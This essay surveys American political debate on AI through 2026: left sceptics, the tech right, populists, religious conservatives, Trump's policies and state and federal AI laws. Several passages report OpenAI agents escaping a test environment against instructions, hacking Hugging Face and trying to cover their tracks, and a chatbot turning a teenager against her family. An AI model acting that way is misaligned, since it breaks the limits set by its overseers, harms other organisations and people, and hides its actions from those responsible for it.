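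The proof does not refute Bender's philosophy, because a Lean proof is a string of symbols and the program that checks it understands nothing. Anthropic also trains Claude on more than predicting text, so the model falls outside the 2020 definition. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still maintains that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form" and that users imagine the mind behind the words, as users of Weizenbaum's ELIZA did. She could consistently add that Claude manipulated form throughout. But then manipulating form was enough to help settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 150 years, so we can no longer expect little of a system because it "only" manipulates form.

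Bender also objects that companies treat test scores as evidence of reasoning without knowing what their systems are doing. The objection is fair for many benchmarks, since a model may do well on a test for reasons that don't carry over to ordinary work. It applies less to a proof, which is correct or incorrect however the machine arrived at it.

In autumn 2025 N+1 said that improvement was already slowing and would stall. But METR's measure of how long a task models can handle rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Jackson argued that AI can't reason, using the example that it often miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". This was weak evidence from the start, because language models receive text in chunks, not letter by letter, so the mistake has more to do with spelling than with logic.

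The sceptics have done better on jobs. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna predict that AI will make jobs worse instead of replacing them. Bender's later article gives the example of translators, many of whom lost their usual work and were offered less money to correct machine translations, though the work is not easier in proportion to the pay cut. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI and then quietly rehired them or brought in gig workers. American unemployment was still low in late 2026, so nobody could say that machines had made workers redundant in general. But *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, as Eye magazine notes. AI has become much more capable since then, and the book's prediction about jobs depends on limits to AI's abilities.

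Many of the same critics expect a financial crash, which could happen even if the technology works. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, but the railways still changed the country.

### Doubting the machine and fearing it

People can consistently call AI both useless and dangerous, though Douthat found this odd. A facial recognition system that misidentifies people is dangerous because it works badly. Kelly Hayes, introducing an interview with Merchant in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, suggested that AI could transform society even if it worked rather badly. Bender says this can happen when officials let software refuse somebody a benefit and then blame the software. She fears letting software make such decisions partly because she doubts that it thinks.

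Some on the left think their own side spends too much effort exposing exaggerated claims about AI. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* treats AI as a set of political projects and argues that eliminating all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. For example, an employer who wants to weaken a union will still want to after being told that chatbots don't understand English.

People can fear losing control of a machine even if it doesn't understand anything. Wiener's warnings in 1960 began with a draughts program. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI had told them not to use the internet, and Hugging Face was hacked whether or not they understood that instruction.

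Phillips was writing in *Jacobin* against fellow leftists. After the escapes and a public resignation at Anthropic, the British socialist Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI could kill everyone. Robinson's question is the better response and deserves an answer. Phillips concedes that the industry has exaggerated before, as with cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually came, and Phillips wants the left to examine the evidence instead of relying on the industry's bad reputation.

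Merchant (2026) took a position between them in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, telling worried readers that AI would not exterminate humanity. He thought they should fear the companies, whose systems had hacked other firms and generated lists of people for governments to kill. He wrote that the systems did so because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them". That describes the kill lists well but fits the Hugging Face attack less well, since the agents had disobeyed an instruction, although OpenAI was still responsible for building and running them. Merchant nevertheless thought the fear of extinction might help the movement against the companies rather than distract from it.

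Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, likewise sees widespread and multiplying problems from AI, but no "digital demon that kills us all". By the autumn, then, a writer on the left or among liberals could take AI seriously while rejecting the prediction that it will cause human extinction.

### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a more developed alternative to dismissal. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they don't expect superintelligence to remake society, because they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients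 to trust it.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof is a checkable task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a failure on a more open-ended one. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

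They want institutional reform rather than the status quo, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A leftist could accept this and keep Merchant's emphasis on bosses and owners without having to insist that AI is just autocomplete.

The argument about slow institutions is strongest for uses of AI that somebody has to adopt. It is less reassuring about systems that escape, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not depend on an organisation changing how it worked. Resilience would help there, because better-defended software is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal using AI or an AI system that nobody directed to attack.

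## How has the right framed AI risk?

In September 2026, after AI agents escaped and hacked other organisations, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. According to Hashim and colleagues, President Trump answered that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that he also called the risks a hoax and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

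Many of Trump's supporters fear AI more than he does. The tech right hopes AI will save lives and make everyone richer, and mainly fears the people who want to restrain it. National populists think rich companies are using AI against workers and children. Religious and family conservatives object to machines replacing people.

### The tech right

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. He says it has gone by many names, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", and he traces many of its ideas to communism. This places AI safety and AI ethics researchers in the same campaign, although the two groups mostly ignore each other's work.

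"Trust and safety" is what technology companies call the teams that remove abuse and misinformation from social networks. Andreessen had linked it to AI a few months earlier in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that social networks began by removing the worst posts, and then officials and pressure groups demanded that they remove more and more. He expected the same people to censor AI in the name of safety, with worse results, because AI would eventually control access to almost everything.

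The manifesto also argues for speed on moral grounds. Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. But by the same arithmetic, if rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, the expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million.

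Andreessen leaves out that second sum because he thinks the danger is imaginary. In the earlier essay he argued that AI is only mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. Gita Jackson made almost the same point from the left. This does not address Wiener's concern that machines would be dangerous because they pursued the goals people gave them, which they could do without being alive.

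Andreessen is just as confident about jobs. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. But the principle shows only that people will have work to sell, and that work might not pay enough to live on. The argument also depends on the surgeon's time being scarce, while a company can run as many copies of a program as its chips allow. Andreessen offers workers no fallback if he is wrong, since he thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

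Andreessen wrote in 2023 that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing. The following year he endorsed Trump. He later said he had changed his mind partly because Biden officials had told him they would let only a few large companies build advanced AI. Mehlman and Perault report that his firm had already warned the UK Parliament of a "government-protected cartel".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, brought these arguments into the White House. He calls people who expect an AI catastrophe "doomers". In August 2025 he said they were mistaken, because they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but several companies had models of similar strength. He has also said he worries more about Orwell's *1984* than *The Terminator*, meaning he fears an AI that lies for political reasons more than one that rebels.

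Sacks made his best-known attack that October, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

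The evidence for this charge is mixed. Anthropic backed a California law on advanced AI, but the law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it spares start-ups. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned prospective investors in 2026 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company would seem to have little reason to exaggerate such risks to investors, although lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in a share prospectus.

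Sacks's claim that Anthropic had ties to Democrats was better supported. The company had hired several of Biden's AI officials, including the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic tried to play down its disagreement with the administration. Clark told Bloomberg that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his views as close to Vice President Vance's, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is a major Democratic donor, so his support for Anthropic may have confirmed Republicans' suspicions about its ties to the party.

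### The national populists

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, tested several of these arguments on voters in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). One came from a speech that Senator Josh Hawley gave in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right. Hawley said AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and would "install a rich and powerful elite", an argument that a trade union leader could also have made. In the same speech, he proposed that only humans should be allowed to drive cars and trucks.

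Steve Bannon has called AI the most dangerous technology in history and complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more rules than developing AI. He predicts that AI will wipe out the office jobs where people in their twenties learn to work. Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to federal preemption of state AI laws partly because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. AI safety researchers also argue that uncertainty about what AI will become is a reason to keep the power to regulate it.

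Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to big tech. Among other things, he said it would stop states from protecting children from predatory apps and conservatives from online censorship. Sacks and DeSantis both oppose censorship, but Sacks expects it from regulators and DeSantis expects it from the companies.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has focused on children, musicians whose voices AI can copy, and bias against conservatives. In 2025 she complained to Google that its Gemma model had generated a false rape allegation against her, and the company withdrew Gemma from one of its services. AI ethics researchers have warned for years that language models generate false and damaging claims about real people, but Blackburn saw the episode as part of a pattern of bias against the right. She later drafted a national AI bill whose title has the acronym "TRUMP AMERICA".

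Most of these complaints concern what companies do with AI that works as they intend. The populists come closest to the concerns of AI safety when they ask who gave a few executives the right to take such risks with everyone else's future.

### Religious and family conservatives

Conservative intellectuals worried about humanity being replaced long before ChatGPT. *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, grew out of the arguments over cloning and stem cells. Its first issue, in spring 2003, included an essay by the political scientist Charles Rubin criticising Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines as humanity's successors. In 2023 the journal's editor, Ari Schulman, argued in *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* that the usual scepticism about AI no longer fitted the evidence.

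Family conservatives have a more immediate concern about AI's effect on children and families. In January 2025 Michael Toscano and several colleagues published a statement in the religious magazine *First Things*, asking the political right to judge technology by whether it strengthens families. Toscano and Stone report that 63 percent of registered voters in their survey opposed AI friends or companions for children. One parent told them that ChatGPT had said "I love you" to his teenage daughter and persuaded her to hate her family.

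Many religious conservatives disagree with most AI safety researchers about what success would look like. Most researchers would welcome a superintelligence that was obedient and kind. Many religious conservatives would still object if it raised children, comforted the lonely and did all the work, because they think people should do those things for one another. They also have reason to distrust a field in which Bostrom and other transhumanists were early leaders.

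Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taken part in effective altruism, tried to combine the two positions at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference. He warned the audience about superintelligence and said the people building it were secular, globalist liberals who wanted mass unemployment and "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income). Andreessen had called fear of AI a communist idea, and Miller said much the same about the AI industry. Both were appealing to listeners who already disliked communism, and neither claim is evidence about whether the machines are dangerous.

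Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. They showed voters statements about AI without naming the speakers, which removed the most obvious partisan cues.

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for an elite | 44% |
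| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape and help American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Thirty-one percent of people rejected Andreessen's statement, almost as many as accepted it. The comparison favored the Pope, because it is much easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that AI is undermining America. It is also limited because the institute campaigns against preemption and did not test a statement about human extinction. Even so, the tech right's own words did poorly when voters could not see who had said them.

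### How "AI safety" came to sound left-wing in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed the most powerful AI models together with civil rights and jobs. It required companies training those models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. A Republican who disliked Biden's policies on race now had a reason to distrust the safety measures as well.

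In February 2024, Google's Gemini model drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. Google had adjusted it to show a variety of people without allowing for cases where variety was absurd. Conservatives took this as proof of "woke AI". Their complaint had some basis in how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers or write rules for them, and the company adjusts the model to fit. The same process can teach a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb and to take a progressive line on gender. The researcher David Rozado tested 24 chatbots in 2024 and found that most gave left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. Companies often called all of this work "safety", so the word came to cover how models answer questions about gender as well as whether they help people build bombs.

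In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

In February 2025, Vance took the message to Paris, where he told the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit that he had come to talk about opportunity. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also promised that AI would help workers and would never become a tool of censorship. The speech addressed concerns of both the tech right and the populists, but not the fear of losing control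 of AI.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the administration objected more to the word "safety" than to the institute's testing. The centre kept much of the institute's work, including tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

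The next month Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. One of the order's examples of bias is a model that said it would be wrong to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On the same day the administration published an AI Action Plan, which the government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents as a way to win a race for "global dominance". The plan also called for research into how models work and how to control them, which safety researchers had wanted for years.

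In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a national framework that would override many of them. The quarrel with Anthropic grew worse two months later, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. By then "woke" could mean refusing to remove limits on weapons and surveillance, and libertarians have often wanted such limits too.

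### Why attack the safety advocates?

Sacks went after Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI in the world, rather than Hawley, who would keep machines from driving trucks. Leicht argues that Anthropic was the politically safer target.

In his account, the tech right has money and expertise but hardly any voters. Religious conservatives can help Republicans win important states, while software engineers live mostly in California, which Republicans will lose anyway. The tech right therefore does best on issues that few voters notice, such as cryptocurrency. AI safety was a similar issue, because the Republican Party had "no AI safety senators" to object. If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or teenagers' mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would have turned on him.

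Some of the record supports Leicht. Trump's December 2025 order directed officials to exempt state child safety laws from the preemption they proposed to Congress. Vance promised to protect workers in the same speech in which he mocked concerns about safety. The administration seems to have made concessions on issues that might split its coalition while reserving its contempt for people outside it.

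Leicht's argument explains the origins of the hostility less well. Andreessen put existential risk on his list of enemies in October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump, when he had no coalition to protect. He was also scornful of fears about jobs. His investments give him a simpler reason to oppose rules on AI, and he may just believe what he says. Leicht mentions other causes, including old feuds within Silicon Valley and mistakes by the safety movement. His argument best explains why officials attack safety advocates more often than they attack populists.

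It also fits 2025 better than late 2026. The "conspiracy" Trump alleged included opponents of data centres, many of whom vote Republican, so attacking them could offend Republican voters even if it offended no Republican senator. Worry about extinction was no longer limited to outsiders either. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 17 percent of Trump voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters.

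### Trump's policy in 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good at breaking into computers, which gave the administration its own reason to worry about AI. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that the models could find unknown flaws in software, write the code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

In May, Trump invited AI executives to the White House to watch him sign an executive order on AI, then called off the signing. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation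 and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

On 2 June he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to design secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government early access to those models and help it pick the partners who will see them next. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

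Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw the order as a sharp change. The administration's view of the problem changed more than its response. Like Biden, Trump now singled out the most capable models for government testing. Biden had selected them mainly by how much computing was used to train them, while Trump's officials would measure what they could do, which is arguably the better test. But Trump only invited companies to report, which Biden had required them to do. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not say what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

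In September the administration's tone changed several times in two weeks. Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). His allies then began a campaign to make Amodei the face of "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Three days after that report, Trump said his own view of AI was "Let's go and let's win", and a few hours later he had dinner with Amodei (Constantin, *Let’s go and let’s win*, 2026).

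Two days after the dinner, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Safety groups have long asked for outside audits. The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The accord does mention possible future laws. Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

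The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He meant the new term as praise, though safety researchers use it for the machine they most fear.

### Shared fears and disputed remedies

The AI safety movement still seems to have little overlap in membership with the Republican Party. Few effective altruists lean right, and Miller is unusual in belonging to both groups. The movement's alliances are less clear. The president calls its warnings a hoax, but guests on Bannon's influential show repeat many of them.

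The right agrees with more of the warnings about AI than Trump's language suggests. House Republicans accept that advanced models are dangerous in the wrong hands, Greene worried about how little anyone knows about their future abilities, and Hawley blames a small elite for imposing them on everyone else. Fewer conservatives have adopted the central claim of AI safety, that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The escapes of 2026 made that claim easier to explain to people who distrust experts by providing real examples.

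Most of the disagreement is about remedies. The tech right sees compulsory tests and licences as central planning, which Andreessen lists among his enemies along with socialism. Populists and family conservatives are much more willing to accept government intervention. Hawley's ban on driverless trucks would interfere with business more directly than the safety tests Anthropic has supported, and about 80 percent of the voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. American conservatives also accept compulsory licences for nuclear power stations and airline pilots. Whether they see a licence for an AI model as left-wing probably depends on how dangerous they think the model is.

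## How did AI law move from agreement to party conflict?

Before ChatGPT, Republicans and Democrats in several states voted together for AI laws. By December 2026, a Republican president was trying to overturn state AI laws, Democratic governors had signed the strictest ones, and rival groups of AI companies and investors had spent tens of millions of dollars against each other in elections.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the years of agreement. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Those who answered probably cared more about AI policy than their colleagues did, and none were from California or Texas. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the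 parties. The parties did differ over method, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred something looser.

### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They concluded that four things can lead to party conflict: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies on each side, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

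In 2019, support for an Idaho bill to regulate pretrial software depended on how the problem was defined. Some courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters of the bill argued that the programs let in racial bias, but other legislators denied that there was any. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that the public should at least be able to inspect the software, because nobody could tell how much weight it gave each factor. He dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Secret software was a new issue, and the parties did not have established positions on it as they did on racial bias.

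In Illinois, the parties split over the choice of policy tool. A 2019 law required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties supported it. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The proposal carried no penalties, but some Republicans voted against it as a burden on small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have seen notification as a first step toward further regulation and Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid further regulation.

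Lobbying shaped a 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. In Idaho, by contrast, Republicans could vote for regulation and still side with an industry, because a trade association of bail insurers had helped draft the state's bill. The association's members would lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail.

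The next year, Colorado restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. A bill about policing alone would probably have divided the parties, but including schools made it partly a bill about education, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy field where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

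Four cases are too few to show which trigger matters most. Six academics also testified for the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses testified against it, and the bill mainly restricted government rather than business. The study covered only bills that became law, so it would have missed any that failed because of party conflict.

Surveys of local government suggest that growing awareness of AI did not, by itself, drive the parties apart. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans expected much the same effects. Most officials foresaw more surveillance and misinformation, for example. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose in both parties:

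| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic officials | 75% | 84% |
| Republican officials | 43% | 68% |
| Gap in percentage points | 32 | 16 |

The gap between the parties on whether government should regulate AI halved in a year. But Democratic officials still supported most of the specific policies in the survey more than Republican officials did, including stronger antitrust rules and requirements that AI systems be safe and fair.

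### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first major American bill to deal with AI causing a catastrophe. None of the state laws in the case studies did. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than almost any other model at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

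Party affiliation did not reliably predict who supported the bill. Supporters included Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump at the time. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm, Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman who had co-chaired Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She was making the distraction claim, but on the same side as the companies that left-wing critics had accused of spreading the distraction.

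Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The state senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and both chambers approved the final version by wide margins. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that because the bill selected models by size and cost, it would miss small models used in dangerous settings and might make the public feel safer than it was. That is a fair criticism of size thresholds, but it is also an argument for a broader law, which most of the companies fighting the bill did not want.

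The four triggers explain part of this. Catastrophe was a new problem on which neither party had a position. Binding regulation would normally have set Republicans against Democrats, but here it divided Democrats, because many of the companies it would have regulated were based in California and had long-standing ties to the state's Democrats.

### Softer laws in three states

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Scott Wiener's bills. It protects whistleblowers, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

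New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

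Illinois's law of July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Newsom had vetoed such a requirement in California two years earlier. Jacobson and colleagues saw roughly the same sequence in Illinois hiring law, where notification came first and heavier duties later.

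Democrats control all three states. Some Republicans have wanted similar laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, proposed a transparency bill for AI developers in 2026, but the White House told the state's Republican leaders that it opposed the bill. Unlike Democrats, Republican legislators who want to act on their worries about advanced AI now have to oppose their own party's president.

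### The fight over preemption

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, but the parties agreed less than that margin suggests. Nearly every House Republican had voted in May for the budget bill that contained the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas championed it and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, who then withdrew her support. Once it was clear that the ban would lose, Cruz voted to remove it too. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

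The senators were also voting on who should regulate AI rather than how strictly, so people as far apart politically as Sanders and Greene could oppose the ban.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders were seeking support for another version by that November. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. Since then the administration has relied on Trump's executive order of December 2025, a set of recommendations to Congress and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

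The pressure may have worked on Colorado anyway. In 2024 the state had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Butler's group complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's Democrats had passed the 2021 insurance law over united Republican opposition, but on AI in general they ended up with notice requirements like those both parties in Illinois had accepted in 2019.

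### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party. One of the four was Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would preempt state laws for three years.

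The draft would have given the safety movement a federal version of the state laws. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing any "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The plans would also have had to cover models that evaded oversight inside the company. Violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, although states could still have regulated how people used them. The federal law would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

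House Democrats and prominent safety groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought this did not justify overriding the states.

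Leicht, who liked the draft, explains the refusal in *The Flood*, an essay published the following month. Safety groups had helped defeat the 2025 ban as part of an alliance with trade unions, child safety groups and populists. Most of those allies would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk alone, so the safety groups couldn't accept such a deal without losing them. The safety groups also expected better offers as the public grew more worried. Carson's group ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the safety provisions, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who considers a compromise will remember what happened to Trahan.

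Carson's objection rests on the difference between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident. If that rule were a ceiling, New York could no longer require reports within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its own to 15. Companies lose most of the benefit of a national rule if it is a floor, because they still have to follow the strictest state's rule.

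### Rival super PACs

The AI industry meanwhile began to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money does not go to elections, and that Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

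Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The aim is to reward friendly candidates in both parties and make everyone else fear an expensive defeat.

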